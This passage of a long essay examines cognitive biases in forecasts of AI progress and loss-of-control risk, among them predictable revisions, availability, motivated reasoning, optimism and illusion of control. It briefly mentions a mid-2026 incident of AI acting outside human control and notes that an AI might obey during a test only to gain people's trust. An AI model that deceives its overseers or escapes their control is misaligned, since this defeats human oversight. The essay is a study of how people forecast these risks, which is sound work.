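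The last possible source of the disagreement was a deeper difference in worldview. The sceptics were "somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly". The concerned started from the fact that large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups used base rates, but from different reference classes. The concerned were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger.

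A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because there are no past examples. That seems right, but it doesn't make the theory any more reliable. Another reader replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. The project covered only AI, so it can't show whether the two groups reason differently in general.

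I don't think the study shows that either side is biased. Samuelson and Zeckhauser could measure the influence of the old water allocation because they gave different students different figures for it. Nobody varied the sceptics' assumptions about change in a similar way, so calling them "anchored" fits the theory that people expect too little change but doesn't establish a bias. There are also reasons to suspect bias among the concerned. Many had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or by others in the effective altruism movement, where many people already worried about AI. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. That could reflect conformity, though Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take a change of mind among trusted peers as a sign of important new evidence.

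The failure to converge is also weak evidence, because the institute had picked people for their strong disagreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports on a survey of 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Usually neither side clearly won, and the most common result was a better understanding of the problem. The survey covered only scholars who had finished a project, so typical results may be worse. Many of the sceptics still found their own forecasts worryingly high, and one said that even a 1% risk was a high risk.

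### The test of predictable revisions

We can sometimes tell that a forecaster is making a mistake before anyone knows whether the event will happen. Suppose Maya puts the chance of some AI development by 2035 at 20%. She thinks there is a 70% chance that in a year's time she will have raised this to 30%, and otherwise she will have lowered it to 10%. Her average future forecast is then

0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% = 24%.

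She should already say 24%. If she expects next year's evidence to raise her forecast on average, she has a reason to raise it now. A consistent forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities she might give later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

Maya can still be more likely to move up than down. Once she says 24%, she has a 70% chance of moving up by 6 points and a 30% chance of moving down by 14 points, so her expected change is zero. A forecaster whose revisions are mostly upward isn't necessarily inconsistent, so we have to consider the size of the revisions as well as their direction.

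If a forecaster updates slowly, moving only halfway to where the evidence points each time, one increase in her estimate will tend to be followed by another. If she overreacts, an increase will tend to be followed by a decrease. If she updates consistently, her past revisions don't help us predict her next one. Finding such a pattern requires many questions, because even when up and down are equally likely, four revisions on a single question will all go in the same direction one time in eight.

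(The cruxes can't provide this test. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the chance of a catastrophe if the event happened, but calculated the chance if it didn't happen from their other answers. They had to assume that participants were consistent to do so.)

Dates need more care than probabilities because a forecaster's median date can move later even when her views haven't changed. Suppose Maya thinks an event has a 5% chance of happening in any given year. At the start of 2026, her median date is about 13 and a half years away, in the middle of 2039. If the event hasn't happened by the start of 2036 and she still gives it 5% a year, her median is the middle of 2049, ten years later than before.

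As time passes without the event, a forecaster's median date moves later at a rate that depends on her forecast. Suppose she is sure that the event will happen between 2026 and 2046, and thinks all dates in that period are equally likely. Her median starts at 2036. If the event hasn't happened by 2031, her median becomes the middle of 2038, so it has moved two and a half years in five years. A median that moves later while nothing happens is therefore not a sign of inconsistency. If it stays at 2036, some other evidence must have persuaded her that the event is closer than she thought.

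### Ten years of revisions

If people consistently gave too little weight to rapid progress, we would expect their AI forecasts to keep moving earlier as the progress arrived. In the late 2010s, researchers' forecasts moved later instead. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues resurveyed machine learning researchers who had been surveyed in 2016, and could match the answers of 49 of them (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Those 49 researchers' combined forecast for a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers had moved from 2062 to 2076.

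The passage of time would explain only about three of these 14 years if the researchers thought the event equally likely in any year. The other 11 might reflect new doubts about progress, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant and could easily be noise.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a larger, new group of researchers in 2019. Their combined date was 2060, compared with a date of 2058 recalculated with the same method for all the researchers from 2016. The new group was asked about an easier milestone, in which machines only needed to beat the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, so the two groups' opinions may have differed more than their dates did.

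Forecasts for some nearer milestones moved much earlier. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to write a New York Times bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 they said 2034. Zhang and colleagues think this may reflect progress in language models. Oddly, the forecast for human-level machines did not move any earlier. The researchers may have been slow to apply what they had learned to the more distant question, or they may have reasonably thought that writing a novel wasn't the main obstacle.

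Researchers surveyed after ChatGPT's release predicted human-level machines much sooner than researchers in an earlier survey had. Many well-known forecasters also moved their predicted dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. Many of them moved the dates later in 2025, then earlier again in early 2026.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that opinion reversed as he was finishing his research for a video on why experts' timelines had grown longer. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said they would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying new ones, he compared their effect on his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake. His reversal was typical of the mood, although he was talking about how useful agents were and not revising a date for AGI. Wiblin attributes much of the change to Claude Opus 4.5.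 He also points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index had kept rising at about the same rate since late 2024, so opinion had swung much more than the index.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains two of the revisions. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Both had moved their timelines later during 2025, but in the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

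Kokotajlo and Lifland had both assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months. After METR published its new estimates and tested more models, Kokotajlo lowered this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought such an AI would need at an 80% success rate, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons kept doubling every four months, that change alone would bring his date forward by about six months.

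These turns look more like overreaction than slow updating. Someone who gives too little weight to new evidence should keep moving in the same direction as similar evidence arrives. These forecasters moved earlier, then later, then earlier again. But a consistent forecaster who is equally likely to move either way would also reverse direction twice in a row one time in four. We also can't count each forecaster as a separate test, because they read one another's work and study the same METR graph.

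The median Metaculus forecast for a general AI system also moved to a later date during 2025. Zucker gives the median as 2032. The median combines the views of whoever chooses to take part, so it can move even if nobody changes their mind. Testing whether people update too slowly requires following the same people over time.

In the first wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, in summer 2025, and again in the eighth, in April and May 2026, participants forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10.

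| Group | Average expected level, summer 2025 | Average expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters cover the 264 who answered both times. Everyone made forecasts for the same fixed year, so there is no median date that could drift later, and the rule that Maya broke applies directly to the expected level. About three-quarters stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up more than one level and 11% moved down more than one.

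One upward revision doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent in 2025, because the progress of the following months may have been a surprise. But the superforecasters started below the experts and moved further, so the gap between them fell from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level in nine months. The spring survey also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming they do so before 2100. The median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050.

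The superforecasters may have been slow to accept what the experts already believed, or they may have been waiting for evidence that had not yet arrived in 2025, as the sceptics of 2023 said they would. LEAP could help tell which by asking participants what they expect to answer a year later. If superforecasters predicted that their own estimates would rise on average, they would be making the same mistake as Maya when she said 20%.

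## Availability: judging by what comes easily to mind

To work out a base rate, a forecaster has to count past cases. People often skip the counting and judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things tend to be easier to remember than rare ones, but it misleads people when examples are easy or hard to recall for some other reason.

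In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) tested the idea by asking 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. The median estimate was that each letter came first twice as often as third. It is easier to think of words that start with K than of words with K as the third letter, such as "ask" and "bike". In another version, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

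### Tornadoes and diabetes

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) tested whether people make the same mistake when they judge danger. Students estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. These are some of the average answers from 39 students who were first told that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year. The averages are geometric means, which keep a few enormous guesses from dominating.

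| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 0 | 88 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

The students mostly overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They also seemed to guess higher for dramatic causes than for quiet ones. They underestimated homicide, but still thought it killed about four times as many people as diabetes, when diabetes actually killed twice as many as homicide. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage contributed to these errors. Their local paper reported almost ten times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide, although suicide was more common. They warned 30 other students that memorable and widely reported deaths would seem too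 frequent, but the warning didn't improve the students' answers.

Psychologists often cite this study as evidence that news coverage distorts people's sense of risk, but the result has not held up well. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) compared it with two later studies of the same causes of death, with 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. In all three countries, the media covered dramatic causes more than their death tolls warranted, but only the Americans of the 1970s overestimated dramatic causes relative to less dramatic ones. Across the three studies, people's estimates followed the deaths they knew of in their own social circles much more closely than they followed media coverage.

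Pachur thinks people rely on examples they can recall, but discount those they know only from the media. If so, a dramatic danger won't necessarily seem likely just because everyone has heard of it. But people judging causes of death can draw on examples from their own lives. Nobody has a friend who lived through a large-scale loss of control of AI, so people might rely on films and news to judge that risk.

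### A catastrophe that nobody remembers

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, uses availability to argue that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction. He starts with flood insurance, which many people refuse even when subsidies make it a bargain. Kates suggested in 1962 that they refuse it because they can't imagine a flood worse than the ones they have experienced. Dams and levees prevent small floods, which makes people feel safe enough to take fewer precautions. Big floods can then do so much damage that average yearly losses go up.

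Yudkowsky concludes that people treat the dangers they have experienced as an upper limit on what could happen. Humanity has never experienced extinction, so people may underestimate its probability. (He notes that the Toba volcanic eruption, about 75,000 years ago, may have left only a few thousand survivors, but that was long before writing existed.) Nobody has experienced a large-scale loss of control of AI either, so the same argument seems to apply.

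People on flood plains had real floods to remember, and they wrongly assumed that the next one would be no worse. People may make a similar mistake about a kind of event that has never happened, but that is a guess, because the flood evidence doesn't test it.

The guesses about causes of death also fit the argument poorly. Smallpox had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, but the students guessed that it killed 88 people a year. They knew that smallpox had once been a terrible disease, so this isn't a perfect parallel for something that has never happened. The figure of 50,000 road deaths may also have raised their guesses, since students who were told about 1,000 electrocutions instead guessed 37 smallpox deaths. Even so, these students overestimated rare dangers when asked about them directly.

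Both findings could be right. Someone who never thinks about floods won't buy insurance, but may overestimate the chance of a flood when a researcher asks about it. Availability could then explain why people take few precautions against losing control of AI. It wouldn't explain why the dates they forecast are too late, because people usually make those forecasts only when asked.

### Imagining it instead

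Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems unique, people judge how likely it is by imagining a story that leads to it from the present, rather than by recalling past cases. The event seems likely if the story is compelling, and almost impossible if they can't think of one. Tversky and Kahneman didn't test this but appealed to readers' experience, expecting many to have noticed it after watching a film in which an accident starts a nuclear war.

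If they were right, availability could make people overestimate the danger from AI, because many people have seen films in which machines turn on their makers. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who mentioned "Terminator" and its killer robots when he talked about AI. But he worried most about losing his job, and he could just as easily picture driverless trucks running up and down the interstate day and night.

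People may also dismiss the danger because it reminds them of a film. *Big bang, low bar* describes a Washington Post article that called existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk" and a Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Emma Hoes of the University of Zurich, who studies how people react to such warnings, called the danger "sci-fi doom" when she announced her results. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* criticises that phrase as inappropriate. These sceptics may have had other reasons for their views, so we can't tell whether science fiction influenced them.

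A vivid story can also make other stories harder to think of. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people who have settled on one scenario struggle to imagine others. Someone who pictures a war with robots and finds it silly might never consider that people could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they can't take them back. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid thought experiments make the dangers of AGI easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may be somewhere else.

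Availability can therefore explain estimates that are too high as well as too low. To test it, researchers would need to measure how easily each person can imagine humans losing control of AI, then check whether this predicts their forecast.

### Easy to picture, hard to date

An event can be easy to imagine and still seem far away. A twenty-year-old can vividly picture herself at eighty but knows it is sixty years off.

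This matters because availability is a theory about how likely something seems, and a change in likelihood may barely affect the date people expect. Suppose Clara gives a 0.1% chance to a large-scale loss of control in each year from 2027 to 2100, or about 7% in total. A frightening film then makes her double the chance for every year, so the total rises to about 14%. Her probability of a loss of control by 2035 also doubles. But her median date for it, assuming it happens by 2100, moves by less than a year.

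If Clara instead felt that AI belonged to the distant future, she might keep the total at 7% but put most of it after 2070. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by asking her for both the total and the date, but not by asking only how worried she is.

It is also not biased to think an event may be rare because it has never happened. If Clara looks through every recorded AI incident, finds no large-scale loss of control and concludes that the chance next year is low, she is relying on a base rate, not on how easily examples come to mind. She may have chosen the wrong reference class, but that is a different error from availability bias.

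### Headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) of the University of Zurich tested whether reading about existential risk changes what people think of AI. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

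Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

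The researchers mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10, a result just short of significance after correction for the many tests. The effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of the two as about equal.

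The headlines about existential risk made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, and this result is more relevant to availability. On a scale from 1 to 5, the headlines raised the average rating by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, where the increase was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range, and was no longer significant after correction.

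So reading about a catastrophe can make it seem slightly more possible, as availability predicts. But the headlines may also have told people something new, such as that experts were worried. Hoes and Gilardi didn't set out to separate these explanations.

The experiments provide even less evidence about timing. Hoes and Gilardi measured capability by asking how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, but came to suspect that this question mixed several judgements. They added a question about how likely each outcome was within the next ten years, which is closer to a forecast. But a rating of 4 out of 10 isn't a 40% probability, and a question about a single ten-year period can't distinguish someone who expects a catastrophe in 2030 from someone who expects it in 2033. If a person decides that the outcome would be worse than she had thought, she can also become more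 concerned without changing her forecast.

Campaigners have found that people worry more about harms closer to their own lives. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They think extinction is a hard subject partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the idea to themselves. Their result resembles Pachur's finding that people judge causes of death by what has happened to those around them, but it is again a finding about concern.

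### Before and after July 2026

If availability affects AI forecasts, people should have predicted earlier dates after the incidents of mid-2026, at least for a while. The July attack on Hugging Face was a real, widely reported example of AI acting outside human control.

No known survey asked for such dates both before and after the incidents. The closest is a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 Americans that ended on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. The share was 36% in August. If both polls were about the same size, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three points more than one time in ten.

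Even a larger change would be hard to attribute to the incidents. By September AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 69% of those polled said they had followed that news. A researcher at Anthropic had resigned over the danger of extinction, and one of his colleagues had put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. People who became more worried may have been responding to these warnings, which gave them new information as well as vivid examples.

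Other polls from the same autumn show public opinion but not how it changed. The Los Angeles Times article reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Someone can think AI is developing too fast without expecting humans to lose control of it soon.

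Yudkowsky's flood argument also suggests that the incidents could have made people less worried about something worse. People contained the July attack, so those who treat the worst event they remember as an upper limit might conclude that people will be able to contain any future incident.

Availability is therefore untested as an explanation for why people misjudge the timing of dangerous AI. Researchers could start with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The institute surveyed the panel in April and May, before the incidents, asking for dates, and could ask the same questions again. A simple experiment could then help separate the effect of recalling an attack from the effect of learning about it. Researchers would recruit people who already know about the Hugging Face attack, remind a random half of them about it, and ask everyone when they expect humans to lose control of AI,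 if ever. The reminder would contain nothing new to them, so if it changed their dates, the likely reason would be that the attack had come more easily to mind.

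## Unwelcome conclusions, optimism and the illusion of control

Someone can remember the Hugging Face attack in detail and still not want to believe that anything worse is coming. If that wish makes her judge the evidence unevenly, that is motivated reasoning. Optimism bias is the tendency to expect too much good and too little bad, especially for oneself. The illusion of control is the tendency to overestimate one's influence over events.

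If optimism or a reluctance to accept unwelcome conclusions explains people's forecasts of AI, they should expect bad outcomes too late, or think them too unlikely, without making the same mistake about good ones. Someone who expects AI-designed cures and AI disasters equally late isn't engaging in wishful thinking. The illusion of control concerns whether people can control AI, rather than when it becomes dangerous. An engineer could correctly expect dangerous capabilities next year and still be wrongly certain that she could switch the system off.

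### Coffee drinkers and bad news

In a review of research on motivated reasoning, Kunda (1990) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Ziva Kunda asked people to read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risks as serious. Men showed no such difference, which counts against the explanation that heavy consumers simply had better reasons to think caffeine was safe.

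Kunda argues, however, that people can believe what they want only if they can find a justification that seems reasonable to them. In another experiment, she and a colleague gave people a detailed description of a study about caffeine and disease. Those with a reason to dislike its conclusion rated its methods as less sound, but they could still tell the stronger parts from the weaker ones. If she is right, we should expect more motivated reasoning about loss of control than about benchmarks, because a test score is much harder to argue away. The evidence on loss of control is indirect and there are serious arguments on both sides, so anyone who wants a reason to dismiss the danger can find one.

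Judging an article harshly also differs from making a forecast. Motivated reasoning would lead people to predict later dates only if wanting an outcome made it seem more likely, and experiments on that have had mixed results. In a 1951 experiment, Marks asked children to predict whether they would draw a picture card from a mixed pack. More of them said yes when a picture won them a point than when it lost them one, although they knew how many pictures the pack contained. Experiments in which adults bet on marked cards gave similar results.

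Most of these experiments recorded guesses or bets, not probabilities. Kunda suggests that wanting an event may change how likely a given probability seems without changing the probability people assign, so that a 60% chance seems "somewhat likely" to someone who wants the event and only "slightly likely" to someone who doesn't. One experiment supports this. People answered on a six-point scale whether they would have to take a test, and their answers differed depending on how much effort they had put into preparing for it. But when asked about people in their situation generally, they gave the same percentages regardless of effort.

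Only one of the experiments Kunda reviews made people work out probabilities from a series of observations, and in that experiment participants' wishes did change their estimates. But they also gave higher probabilities to events that happened less often, so they had understood little of what they saw. Surveys about AI usually ask for percentages or dates, which seem harder for wishes to change. However, AI forecasters have to infer probabilities from past events, as the participants in that experiment did.

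Comparing people's hopes with their forecasts won't settle the matter either, because a forecast can also change what people hope for. In 1960, McGuire persuaded people that certain events were more likely, and they came to see those events as more desirable. If people who expect powerful AI soon also tend to welcome it, they may have started to welcome it only after accepting the date.

### When most people really are safer than average

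In the classic experiment on optimism bias, *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. The events included owning a home, living past 80 and getting lung cancer. On average, students thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Since the students can't all be luckier than average, Weinstein concluded that they were too optimistic.

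*Unrealistic optimism about future life events: A cautionary note* (2011) challenges that conclusion by showing that unbiased answers can produce the same pattern for purely statistical reasons. For example, suppose 10 students in a class of 100 have a family history that gives them a 55% chance of some disease, and the other 90 have a 5% chance. The average is 10%. If everyone knows their own risk and answers on a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), the 90 might answer −1 and the 10 might answer +3. The average answer is then −0.6, which looks like optimism even though every student is right. The differences would cancel out in percentage points, but the scale stops at +3, which is too low to reflect how far above average the 10 are.

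For a very common misfortune, the same reasoning works in reverse, because most people have a slightly higher risk than average. *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* reports this kind of reversal, with people too pessimistic about common bad events and rare good ones. The paper attributes this partly to egocentrism. People think about their own chances and pay too little attention to everyone else's, so they feel unusually safe from rare misfortunes. A general tendency to expect good things can't explain pessimism about common misfortunes.

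People may still have an optimism bias, but researchers can't establish it just by asking them to compare themselves with the average. They also need to know each person's actual risk.

The same problem affects surveys about AI and work. Most workers could correctly expect AI to disrupt other people's jobs more than their own, so that expectation alone doesn't show optimism bias. Suppose AI replaces one worker in five over the next decade, and everyone can tell whose jobs are at risk. Four workers in five would then be right to think their own job is safer than average. To find out whether workers are too optimistic, researchers would have to record their forecasts and later check who lost their jobs.

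Even if this optimism bias were proven, it would explain little about when people expect humans to lose control of AI. The bias makes people think they are less at risk than others, but a large-scale loss of control would affect nearly everyone. It could matter more inside AI companies, where each team might think its own system is safer than its competitors'.

### Does choosing a ticket make people feel lucky?

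Langer (1975) argued in *The Illusion of Control* that people become too confident about games of chance that resemble games of skill. In her best-known experiment, some people chose their own lottery ticket and others received one. When she offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96, although every ticket was equally likely to win. Clark and Wohl (2021) describe another of her experiments, which varied how involved people were with their lottery ticket. When she offered to swap it for one in a lottery with obviously better odds, 64% of those who had been involved over several days kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of those who had done everything at once.

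But people may keep a ticket for other reasons. Bar-Hillel and Neter gave students lottery tickets and offered them a small payment to swap. Fewer than half agreed, but more than 90% agreed to swap a pen on the same terms. The researchers ruled out that students overestimated their own ticket's chances. They concluded that students kept their tickets to avoid regretting the swap if the original ticket won.

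Other researchers have struggled to reproduce Langer's result. Kühberger and colleagues (1995), quoted in the blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), tried four times to replicate her findings and those of a similar study, and failed each time. In the largest test, *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2021), Klusowski, Small and Simmons ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and expected to find the effect. In one experiment, people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, then rated their chance of winning from 1 to 9. Those who chose gave an average rating of 5.49, and those who didn't gave 5.45. In another, people could bet up to 50 cents on their number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average.

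In the few cases where choosers did feel luckier, Klusowski and colleagues found that choosing hadn't caused the feeling. Imagine that some people believe the middle one of three tickets is lucky. They will all take it if they can choose, but only a third of them will get it if the tickets are handed out at random. The choosers will be more confident on average, but only because more of them have the ticket they already believed in.

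These results undermine the idea that choice creates an illusion of control, but Langer also attributed the illusion to competition, familiarity and involvement, which Klusowski and colleagues did not set out to test. Unlike lottery players, AI developers have some control over their systems. They might overestimate how much they have, but lottery experiments can't show whether they do.

### Critch's list

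In 2018 Andrew Critch listed several biases that could stop developers from noticing that they had lost control of an AI system. He wrote the list for his paper with Krueger on "prepotent" (unstoppable) AI, but removed it because a prospective co-author worried that AI researchers wouldn't know the psychology. He published it separately years later. Many psychology experiments had recently failed to replicate when he wrote the list, so he tried to choose effects that had held up.

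Critch was concerned about two mistakes. Developers might not realise that a system is prepotent, or they might realise it and wrongly believe that the system is safe. He thought that the illusion of control could contribute to both, as could scope insensitivity, which is a failure to respond to differences in scale. (In one study, people would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000.) He added three biases that could contribute to the second mistake:

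- Escalation of commitment, or the sunk cost fallacy, could keep a team working on a design that is hard to make safe because the team has already put so much into it.
- The mere-exposure effect makes people like things more as they become familiar, so developers might come to trust a system because they have worked with it for months.
- Optimism bias could convince developers that their system is safer than other people's, or that any harm it does will not reach them.

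None of these would make a developer forecast a later date for dangerous AI. They concern how she judges a system she already has, so they affect the size of the risk. But if they lead her to trust the system too much, she could be late to notice that she is losing control of it. Escalation of commitment could also increase the danger without changing anyone's estimate of it. Scope insensitivity could make people overestimate a risk as well as underestimate it, as Critch acknowledges.

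The evidence for the list is uneven. Researchers have found escalation of commitment in software teams, which are close to the people Critch was worried about. The mere-exposure effect appeared reliably in an analysis of 208 experiments, but those experiments measured liking, and a developer can like a system without thinking it is safe. For the illusion of control, Critch cited a 1996 analysis of 53 experiments, and the large experiments by Klusowski and colleagues came after he wrote the list.

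### Remedies and the evidence for them

*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025, *AI and Ethics*) reviews a much longer list of biases that seemed relevant to AI safety, leaving out those with less convincing evidence. For most of them, it suggests a remedy and an experiment that could test whether the bias affects judgements about AI, but it reports no results from such experiments.

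The biases in their review that bear most directly on timing are the planning fallacy, overconfidence and anchoring (staying too close to a number someone else has mentioned). Most of the others concern how large the risk is, whether people notice warnings, or whether they act on them. The table gives examples.

| Bias | What it could distort | Proposed remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
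| Planning fallacy: expecting projects to finish too soon | Timing | Use the median duration of at least five similar projects, or double the first estimate | Many past projects took up to twice as long as planned |
| Overconfidence: giving ranges that are too narrow | Timing | Explain calibration and give people feedback on their errors | In an experiment, people improved but remained far from well calibrated |
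| Misjudging combined probabilities | Size of the risk | Reward accuracy and let people consult each other | Small incentives cut the error rate on one puzzle from 58% to 33% |
| Illusion of control | Size of the risk | Show people their own faulty reasoning, then teach them how to test causes | An experiment with adolescents |
| Ostrich effect: avoiding bad news | Noticing warnings | Check progress regularly and seek criticism | None cited |

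Even the biases about timing don't all make forecasts too late. An AI company that falls for the planning fallacy will expect to finish its next system sooner than it will. The same mistake is more dangerous in a safety team, which will expect its safeguards to be ready before they are. Overconfidence makes a forecaster's range of dates too narrow at both ends, so they might rule out both next year and the next century with little reason.

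Misjudging combined probabilities can distort estimates of when people will lose control of AI, as well as how likely they are to lose it. Roy-Stang and Davies describe an experiment in which people could bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red. They consistently preferred the second bet, which wins 48% of the time, to the first, which wins 52%. If there were seven independent ways to lose control of AI, each with a 10% chance, the total risk would also be 52%, and people would probably guess too low. The same arithmetic applies to a 10% risk in each of seven years. Someone who underestimates how quickly these risks add up will put her median date too late, even if she estimates each year's risk correctly.

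However, the remedy in the table comes from tests of a different error, in which people judged it more likely that a woman was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller at all. Learning to avoid that error may not make people better at adding up risks.

Roy-Stang and Davies offer no remedy for optimism in their review. They note that people can be prone to either optimism or pessimism, depending on the person and the circumstances, and doubt that any general recommendation is possible. They are more confident about the illusion of control. Citing research on financial traders, they say that stress and competition make it worse, and suggest that developers racing to release products may be especially vulnerable.

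They propose testing this with an online game in which people work with an AI that follows their instructions 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, then rate their control from 0 to 10. A rating of 9 for an AI that obeys 80% of the time would be hard to interpret, since players aren't told that each point stands for 10%. Researchers could instead ask players how many of their next 20 instructions the AI will follow, then check their answers. Roy-Stang and Davies point out a more serious limitation, which is that an AI might obey during the game only to gain people's trust.

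### Whose wishes?

Anyone can explain away an opponent's forecast by pointing to what the opponent wants. A developer with shares in an AI company has a motive to believe that its systems are safe, and a safety researcher has a motive to believe that her work is urgent. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sort sceptics' arguments by the "type of mistaken thinking involved" and hope to reveal the critics' motivations, but they also say they can't in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive. That restraint is sensible. One argument they reject is that superintelligent machines are hundreds of years away, and a sceptic's motives for saying so don't affect whether it is true.

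Kahan notes in *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. He adds that motivated reasoning may itself lead us to see the problem only in people who disagree with us.

Existing forecasts provide only hints of wishful thinking about AI. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament expected too much progress on clean energy, which most people want, and too little on AI. That fits the pattern, but the AI questions were about performance on mathematics and reading tests, and few people dread AI improving at those. Meikle's experiments, including those in *Unaware and Unaccepting*, are more relevant, but they asked people whether they accepted a conclusion about AI, not when they expected a good or bad outcome.

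Kunda says that to detect the influence of a wish, researchers have to give the same message to people with opposite wishes, or give messages with opposite conclusions to people who share a wish. For AI, they could ask when a system will be able to find serious flaws in hospital software without human help. They would tell a random half of the participants that hospitals will use the system to repair their software, and the other half that criminals will use it to attack. Both groups would be predicting when the same ability will arrive, so their answers should match. If the second group gave later dates, it would probably be because they didn't want to believe the bad news.

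Researchers could run the test with AI developers, safety researchers and members of the public to see whose dates moved most. A gap between the two groups could mean that one was too pessimistic, the other too optimistic, or both, so researchers would not know which dates were wrong until such a system existed.

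## How the wording of a question changes the date

Researchers who weren't looking for wishful thinking gave randomly chosen groups different descriptions of what seems to be the same AI development. The groups' predicted dates for it differed by decades. Anyone who compares dates from different surveys can therefore mistake a difference in wording for a bias.

### Every task or every job

The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a survey from October 2023. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted, had recently published at six leading AI venues. The researchers found no sign that the low response rate had distorted the results much.

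One group of 1,714 researchers forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A different group, of 774, forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The first group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047, and the second group's in 2116.

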